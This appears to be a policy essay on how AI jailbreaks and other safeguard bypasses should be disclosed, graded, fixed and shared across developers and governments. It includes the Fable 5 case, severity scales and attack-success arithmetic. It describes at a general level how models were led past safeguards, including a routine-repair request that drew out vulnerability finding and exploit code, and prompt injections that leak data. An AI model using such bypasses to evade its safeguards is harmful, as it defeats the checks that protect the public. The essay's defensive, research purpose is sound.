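Software companies and security researchers have had decades to settle how to handle a flaw that one person knows about and many people could exploit. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after a time for repair:

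1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker or to a coordinator.
2. The maker reproduces it and judges how serious it is.
3. Both sides keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maker prepares a fix.
4. The maker releases the fix, and someone publishes a notice that identifies the flaw and the affected versions.

If a flaw affects products from several makers, a coordinator can contact all of the makers. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988. It normally publishes the flaw 45 days after first trying to reach the maker, whether or not a fix is ready. The deadline gives a slow company a reason to hurry and prevents any one company from keeping the flaw secret forever.

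The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to start with a dedicated email address or web form for vulnerability reports, so that each report reaches someone who can help fix the problem.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint blog post from September 2025, the NCSC and UK AISI considered how far this approach suits AI. They call a jailbreak a "safeguard bypass" and distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that their advice draws on UK AISI's safeguard evaluations and its experience judging the attack competition with Gray Swan.

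According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post recommends that a developer:

- define the programme's scope clearly, so participants know what counts as success;
- carry out an internal review and deal with the first weaknesses before launch;
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier.

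The post also warns that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't make a model safer by itself. A company without good basic security may mishandle the reports. The two agencies left several problems open for research, including how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where customers will use the model, and how organisations should work together on attacks that transfer between models.

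### Where the comparison with software fails

A programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, rewrite them and check that the flaw has gone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its weaknesses are therefore often harder to locate, though they can be easy to exploit. Testers can report that a jailbreak works without identifying what needs to be repaired.

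It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. In software, the embargo ends when the fix is released. A developer can block a reported jailbreak within a day and still have a model that is vulnerable to variants of it, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6. If the finder then publishes the method, readers may be able to find a variant that works. In one case, after government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic avoided this problem by redesigning its safeguards against the whole class of attack, but a redesign takes longer than a patch.

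Public notices about jailbreaks are riskier than notices about software flaws. A software notice can name the faulty component without explaining how to attack it, and turning that notice into an attack usually takes skill. If a jailbreak is written in ordinary language, a one-sentence description of the method may be all an attacker needs.

When several software products share a flaw, it often comes from a component they all use, and the component's maintainer can write one fix for all of them. But a jailbreak can work on models that different companies built separately. Each company then has to make its own fix, and an open-weight model that people have already downloaded may never get one.

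Some findings resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on two conventional flaws, and fixing either one might have stopped it. That probably helps explain why the fix took only a day, so that speed is a poor guide to how fast a company can deal with a jailbreak.

### One attack, several recipients

If a tester finds a universal jailbreak on one company's model and it also works on models from three other companies, all four companies need to know. Whether the tester may tell them depends partly on the agreements the tester has signed.

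In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) examine this problem from the perspective of people who find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, has reported jailbreaks to companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of those companies. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. The table compares those routes with CERT/CC's.

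| Route | Open to | Payment | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Apparently only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Unclear, since the agreement covers all findings |
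| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Allowed |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | No | CERT/CC can contact them itself |

The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons apply even to jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A participant who finds that an attack also works on a competitor's model may therefore have to either break the agreement or leave the competitor uninformed.

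Confidentiality is useful because a jailbreak can do harm if it becomes public before it is fixed. But confidentiality needn't be permanent or stop testers from telling other companies' security teams. Participants in Anthropic's cyber programme may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that pressure from the US government explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risks does.

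These terms apply to bounty participants. The confidentiality terms that bind CAISI and UK AISI are in their agreements with developers. Outsiders can't tell whether those agreements impose the same restriction or none.

Even without a confidentiality agreement, reporting a flaw to many organisations is tedious. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, which had between 7 and 53 fields each. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

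### Developers without a jailbreak programme

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google says it excludes them because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Longpre and colleagues add that Google's programme does cover three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines, and sends problems with forbidden content elsewhere.

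Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting tools inside the products. One lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but the user gets no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting illegal content. Neither has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

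Detailed reports of attacks are useful even though, as Google rightly argues, blocking one reported attack rarely removes the underlying weakness. A company doing long-term work on its safeguards can use the reports to learn which attacks currently get through, and it can often block those attacks in the meantime. Google's argument supports not promising quick fixes more than it supports refusing detailed reports.

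SpaceXAI gives people an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted without answering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage replies, since a record that a company knew about a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

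### Who could pass a report on

Developers already have one channel for sharing information with each other, through an agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use this channel regularly for jailbreak data and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member usually reaches the others. The agreement does not cover companies outside the forum.

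CERT/CC has already coordinated at least one case involving several developers. In April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about two attacks in ordinary language that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. This shows that a software vulnerability coordinator can handle a transferable jailbreak. However, the notice described both methods in general terms, which may be enough to reproduce such simple attacks.

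Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to make such cases easier to report. Two of its developers had earlier announced a call by 34 authors for shared reporting channels and protection for outside researchers, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). A finder fills in one form with six required fields. The software then creates a machine-readable report and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should get it, and the finder chooses which of them to include. When FLARE-AI came out in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

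It connects to CERT/CC's system, among others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They look for the same weakness in other products, which is hard for someone who has tested only one model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further, with an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would:

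- accept reports all year from people whose identity it has checked;
- grade them by one standard, with help from outside specialists;
- notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo;
- help finders publish afterwards, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took.

This would solve the reporting problem that transfer creates, because finders would no longer have to inform other companies themselves. Paying finders might also attract some who would otherwise post a jailbreak on social media or sell it. The scheme's main weakness is that developers would have to join voluntarily and accept someone else's judgement of how bad their models' flaws are. A store of working jailbreaks for every major model would also be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues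 recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI by default keeps no central copy of the reports.

The US executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury and other departments 30 days to form a similarly named "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that choose to take part. It has a different job, which is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and organise the distribution of patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks and mainly addresses flaws in ordinary software, which advanced models can now find in large numbers.

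Officials could still decide to use the clearinghouse for jailbreaks. In a single commitment, Anthropic promises to participate in the clearinghouse and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but it doesn't say that those notices will go through the clearinghouse. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps run the clearinghouse, breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. The section of the order that creates the clearinghouse doesn't limit how the agencies may use what they learn.

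### Whether a government has to disclose

When an American agency discovers a software flaw, the government can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, law enforcement or military operations. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017 ("equities" are the competing interests of different agencies). The agency submits a flaw that is new and not publicly known, other agencies declare whether they have an interest in it, and a board with members from across government decides. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it would be in operations. The charter favours disclosure in most cases but permits secrecy.

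GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, published its own Equities Process in 2018. This process also starts from a preference for disclosure. Officials then consider whether the flaw can be fixed, how much the intelligence agencies need it, and how much danger keeping it secret would create for users.

Neither process expressly covers jailbreaks. The US charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A lawyer might stretch the first part to include jailbreaks. But the charter excludes the misuse of a device's available features, and getting a chatbot to answer a question it should refuse looks much more like misuse than like breaking into a computer. The conventional flaws in ChatGPT Agent would easily fit the definition. Prompt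 injections are harder to classify because they can make an agent leak private data without any fault in the surrounding software.

The executive order doesn't extend the US process to AI models, so no published American or British rule clearly requires an agency to tell a developer about a jailbreak, or even to consider whether to. CAISI and UK AISI still report what they find, because doing so is part of their purpose and their agreements.

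An agency has little reason to keep jailbreaks for its own country's models secret, because developers often give government testers versions without safeguards. It may have more reason to keep jailbreaks for a foreign company's model secret. Suppose an intelligence agency finds a prompt injection that works on an assistant used by another country's officials. Keeping it secret might give the agency a useful source of information. But if the same injection works on assistants at home, secrecy also leaves the agency's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. An agency should therefore test techniques found on foreign models against domestic ones before deciding to keep them secret.

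### China's rules and Microsoft's response

China has gone much further towards compulsory reporting. Rules that took effect on September 1, 2021 require software and hardware makers to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid giving unpublished vulnerability details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

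A central record of reported flaws can help a government warn users and press companies to fix them. But the Chinese ministry that collects the reports may learn of a flaw long before a fix exists. A 2023 Atlantic Council study found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including some with ties to China's main civilian intelligence service.

The rules were written for ordinary products and don't mention jailbreaks, so it is unclear how Chinese officials would treat one. A company that wanted to avoid trouble might report a jailbreak anyway.

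Microsoft has faced this problem in its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so they can prepare defences. In July 2025 hackers attacked many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft and others attributed at least some of the attacks to Beijing, and Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that several experts suspected a leak from the programme.

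Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) recounts that Microsoft had already accused a Chinese member of breaking its confidentiality agreement in 2012. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two others of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign.

Microsoft then restricted early access for members in countries where companies have to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now get a general written description of a flaw instead of code that demonstrates it, as Paganini (2025) reported in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. Because the restriction is based on a country's reporting law, Microsoft doesn't have to prove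 that a particular company leaked anything.

The same compromise would give less protection when applied to jailbreaks, because a written description of the method can be enough to carry out the attack. A developer sharing jailbreak data would have to remove more detail, perhaps giving only the type of attack and the kind of classifier that stops it.

### Whether Chinese evaluators should join pre-release tests

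Governments have disagreed about China's role in AI testing since at least November 2023, when the UK held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China, arguing that a serious strategy has to involve all the leading AI powers. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged him to withdraw the invitation. China attended and signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks, but it was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed with companies there on testing models before release.

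Transfer is a good reason to include Chinese government evaluators in joint tests. If an attack works on both American and Chinese models, each side's discoveries can protect the other's users. A terrorist can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a gap in either country's models endangers people in both. A Chinese model distilled from an American one may share more of its weaknesses. Joint tests could also help the two governments trust each other's results, which they would need for any agreement on limits.

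The main argument against letting foreign governments test models is the access that serious testing requires. Government testers have received models without safeguards, classifier scores, and documents listing known weaknesses. A foreign government with this access could use a dangerous model before its maker had released it, and would learn how to attack the finished product. Testers can also give away secrets through their questions, because a detailed test on weapons shows what its writers know. China's reporting rules and the suspected leaks at Microsoft make a promise of confidentiality hard to rely on. Chinese officials have similar reasons for caution about CAISI, whose agreements with developers are meant partly to inform the US government about international competition in AI.

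Two governments can compare their testing methods without giving each other access to unreleased models. They could run the same harmless tasks on open-weight models and check whether their graders and success rates agree. If one government then finds a dangerous jailbreak on its own models, it could warn the other about the type of attack after its own fix is in place. This warning would come later and provide less protection than sharing the attack itself, but it would reveal much less if the other government acted in bad faith.

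Joint tests of unreleased models would need far more trust. A government considering them should first assume that everything its partner sees will reach that country's intelligence services, then work out how much harm that would do and share only what keeps the harm acceptable.

### Conditions for sharing a transferable attack

Every extra recipient can protect another model, but can also leak. If each has an independent chance q of leaking the attack before the fixes are ready, the chance that at least one of n recipients does so is

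1 − (1 − q)^n

If each developer has a 2% chance of leaking an attack, telling 12 developers creates a 22% risk of a leak. If the tester first tries the attack on all 12 models and finds that it works on only four, telling those four developers creates a risk of 8%. By testing for transfer before sharing, the tester can therefore help protect the models known to be vulnerable at about a third of the risk. The tester may have missed a model on which the attack works only occasionally, so the other eight developers should still get a general warning later.

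Several further conditions come from the proposals and practices above:

- Limit confidentiality to what is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also allow finders to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Start the embargo for all affected developers on the same day. Otherwise the first one to fix its model may publish while others are still vulnerable.
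- Adjust the detail to the recipient's legal duties, as Microsoft does. The rule should apply to every country with compulsory reporting, whether or not it is an ally.
- Keep working attacks in as few places as possible. A central body can hold a record of who knows about each attack without holding the attack itself.
- Put limits on government use in writing. A developer that tells CAISI about a jailbreak should know whether the NSA may use it against a foreign model.

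The last condition is the hardest for outsiders to check. An intelligence agency's promise not to use an attack would probably need oversight by someone who can see classified records. Without that oversight, companies have a reason to tell the government less, particularly if they have many customers abroad.

Someone also has to decide when the embargo ends. A fixed date is fair to the finder and to companies that work quickly, but a slow developer's models could still be vulnerable on that date. Publishing only the type of attack then, and the details once every affected service has a fix, would reduce the danger. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of open-weight models, so the details of attacks on them may have to stay private for as long as people use those copies.

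## Grading a jailbreak, fixing it and checking the fix

When a developer receives a report of a jailbreak, it has to judge how serious the jailbreak is, choose a fix and check whether the fix works. All three were publicly disputed in June 2026, when a bypass of Claude Fable 5 led to the model's withdrawal for 19 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's model card in reporting that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges in hours and extended it to longer agentic work in days. Both accounts can be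 true if that jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal. Testers have not agreed on how many kinds a universal jailbreak must cover.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, Amazon researchers got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, using what Anthropic describes as little more than a request for routine repair work. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

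On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique.

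### Disagreement over how serious the bypass was

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

The directive cited national security but gave no details, and most of the government's reasons came from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem more than the problem itself. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the problem was far more serious than Anthropic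 described. A person close to Anthropic said the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Dozens of practitioners called the controls misguided, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Ma (2026) reported in *'It's not a jailbreak'* that the head of one cybersecurity company said the Amazon research was defensive and was not a jailbreak.

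Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the output in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, which might expose more abilities than the report demonstrated. To settle that, someone would have to use the bypass to look for flaws that other models can't find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

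The exploit code is also evidence against Anthropic's description of the work as routine, because Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block automatic exploit writing. The safeguards probably failed here, even if little harm resulted.

According to Anthropic, CAISI praised both the old and the new safeguards. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so its praise for the old safeguards somewhat supports Anthropic's side. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A letter from Lutnick reportedly records that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to tell the government about malicious activity.

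Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't say in its post that CAISI verified the 99% figure, though some commentators have written that it did.

FAR.AI published better independent evidence four weeks later. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably, based on tests under identical conditions. An attacker could reliably jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

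### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent when the government and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

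| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
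| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

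Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum. Assessors can't lower it, but they can raise it if a jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes much more dangerous when combined with another open finding. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples, which range from a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0, to a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4.

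Another example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw just before then, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

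By this logic, the Fable 5 bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything it allowed, and could be CJS-3 or CJS-4 if the officials are right. With a shared scale, the two sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed a joint test to settle the disagreement.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws two warnings from the history of software scoring. The first is that CVSS was a poor guide to which flaws organisations should fix first, because it ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and what the affected system could reach. The CJS scale has a similar gap, since a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot can get the same score as a jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems. The second warning is that developers who maintain the scale would be grading their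 own products.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do the grading instead. Its four axes are universality, depth (whether the jailbreak survives long conversations and agentic work), the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail halfway through a long attack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating in November 2026, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

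### Scoring a jailbreak that works on several developers' models

Neither the CJS scale nor the CNAS proposal has an axis for the number of models affected. CJS breadth measures how many kinds of attack a jailbreak allows, so a technique that works on one company's model can get the same score as one that works on four companies' models.

The capability axis can even make a transferable jailbreak look harmless. Suppose one technique gets models from companies A and B to find flaws that no other tool can find. If each company treats the other's model as an existing tool, each can conclude that attackers gain nothing from jailbreaking its own. Both then record CJS-0, although attackers had no such ability before somebody found the technique. The comparison should therefore exclude anything that attackers can get only by using the same jailbreak. But A is right to count B's model if it answers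 without a jailbreak.

The other two axes also depend on the model. A technique may work immediately on A's model but need an hour of adaptation on B's. A technique also becomes easier to discover as more models share the weakness, because someone experimenting with any of them may find it.

A single score would hide these differences. Testers could score the technique on each affected model, use the highest score to set the urgency of the shared response, and list every model that remains vulnerable. If developer A fixes its model in two days and developer B takes a month, attackers can keep using the jailbreak on B's model until B fixes it. The CJS rules allow assessors to raise a level when a fix will take a long time. For a transferable jailbreak, they should base that decision on how long the slowest developer will take.

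Officials following CNAS's proposed procedure would collect most of the necessary evidence. They would reproduce each reported attack, create variants and try them on models from across the industry before grading the attack.

### Kinds of fix

A developer can change the classifiers, the model, a user's access or everyone's access. The speeds below are rough, because companies publish few figures.

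| Fix | Likely speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Update a classifier | A day to a few weeks | More harmless requests blocked |
| Retrain the model | Usually longer, because the whole model needs retesting | Changes in unrelated behaviour, or the return of old weaknesses |
| Suspend or ban accounts | Minutes to days | Innocent users locked out, while others can still use the attack |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Hours | Legitimate users lose it too |

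Classifier updates are often the best first response because they don't change the main model. For Fable 5, the update caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. To reduce the disruption, Anthropic notifies the user and passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8. A second check can also reduce unnecessary refusals. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a first classifier that uses little compute sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

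Retraining can remove a weakness from the model, while classifiers leave it exploitable by any attack that gets past them. But new refusal training can also make the model decline more harmless requests, and its effect on other attacks is hard to predict.

Banning an account blocks one user, but other people can still use the same jailbreak. Bans also require records of what people asked. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that the policy hurts its relations with customers.

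Withdrawing a model stops every variant of a jailbreak at once, but it also cuts off legitimate users. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5, including defenders who needed it to find flaws in their own software. CNAS suggests matching the response to the jailbreak's severity, with identity checks as a step between a patch and a full withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections immediately. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

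### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

A fix is more useful if it also stops attacks that nobody has reported yet. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rapid Response* that a developer may need only one example of each jailbreak strategy to build such a fix. They had a language model generate many similar jailbreaks from the example, then trained a classifier on the whole collection. The classifier reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks like the examples and more than 15 on a set that differed more from them.

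Later evidence supports this for close relatives of known attacks. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime*, which was retrained weekly, kept up with most new jailbreaks, but not with automated methods absent from its training data. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier also came from a single report, although the 99% figure covers only the technique in that report.

No collection of examples will be complete. Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Fixes can still make attacks much harder, because the proof doesn't show that the remaining jailbreaks are easy to find.

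### Why released open weights cannot be patched

All four kinds of fix depend on the developer controlling the system that the attacker uses. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running that copy, and has no reason to switch when the developer publishes a safer version. The attacker can also run the old copy without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, and retrain it to refuse less.

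A developer can still protect its own hosted service and fix the weakness in the next model, but this doesn't always happen. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the new model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks.

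The gap between open and closed models remained large in November 2026. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the leading open-weight model gave forbidden help on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best below 1%.

The most lasting protection for an open-weight model is to keep dangerous abilities out of it before release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) discusses two ways to do this. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, but much of that material also has legitimate uses, and it is unclear how well removing it works. A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but researchers have found ways around current methods.

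Open-weight models, which can't be patched, also affect the grades of later jailbreaks. If an open-weight model can do something dangerous, attackers have permanent access to that ability. A jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a closed model then scores lower for capability gain, even though the world has become more dangerous.

### How long repairs take

Published repair times measure different things, so they can't be used to rank companies. The last two rows are assumptions about a hypothetical developer, taken from Clymer and colleagues' safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low).

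| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, two flaws found by CAISI | CAISI reports them | OpenAI deploys a fix | One business day |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, more than a dozen UK AISI findings | UK AISI reports each one | OpenAI changes the product, its enforcement or its classifiers | Not published |
| Fable 5, suspension | Directive arrives on June 12 | Anthropic removes access | Same day |
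| Mythos 5, partial return | Directive arrives on June 12 | Government approves access for some US organisations on June 26 | 14 days |
| Fable 5, public return | Directive arrives on June 12 | Users regain access on July 1 | 19 days |
| Safety case, routine patch | Developer learns of a jailbreak | Updated model and classifiers go live | Up to 24 hours |
| Safety case, rising risk | Evaluation predicts too much risk | Developer brings the risk back down | Up to one month |

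OpenAI's one-day repair closed conventional software flaws, so UK AISI's work on the same product is a better guide to how developers deal with jailbreaks. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that UK AISI had versions of the model that would not refuse, and that it could read the safety monitor's reasoning. This access made it easier to trace failures to a particular safeguard. OpenAI has not said how long the jailbreak repairs took, and for GPT-5.5, UK AISI has not even confirmed that the final fix worked.

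The 19 days for Fable 5 include negotiations and government testing as well as work on the classifier, which may have been ready well before July 1. They do not include the time between Amazon's discovery and the directive.

Outside testers can't count on a quick response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action, even when the report comes from an organisation they hired. Developers could make their figures comparable by publishing four dates for each serious jailbreak: when the report arrived, when they reproduced the attack, when the fix went live and when an outsider confirmed the fix.

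### How fast a fix needs to be

The safety case explains why blocking a jailbreak within a day can be fast enough for some threats. In its scenario, a beginner works on a weapon for weeks or months and can use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the time goes into practical work. If the developer blocks each jailbreak within a day, the beginner has to keep finding new ones.

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers for a project, can use only three a day, and takes seven hours to find a jailbreak. If one jailbreak works for all 20 days, the attacker spends seven hours getting around the safeguards. If faster patching limits each jailbreak to one day, the attacker needs 20 of them, which takes 140 hours, or 20 times as much work.

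This depends on the developer noticing each jailbreak on the day the attacker first uses it, and on the attacker being unable to collect all the answers at once. Someone who wants 60 software exploits might get them all on the first day, and a patch the next morning would then come too late.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a one-month deadline left time to spare. They stress that the one-month deadline is arbitrary and that their method doesn't solve the problem of attacks that take only a few days.

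### What blocking 99% of attempts achieves

If safeguards block 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Account monitoring lowers the chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance of success before the ban is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. An attacker with five accounts again has 100 attempts and a 63% chance of success, unless identity checks make new accounts hard to get or the developer links the five together.

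Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The last two columns show what those rates would mean over repeated attempts if the attempts were independent.

| Chance per attempt | Within 20 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
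| 1% (hypothetical) | 18% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 25% | 76% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 69% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier may return the same result every time it sees the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt 100 times can be little more likely to succeed than trying it once. Attackers also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

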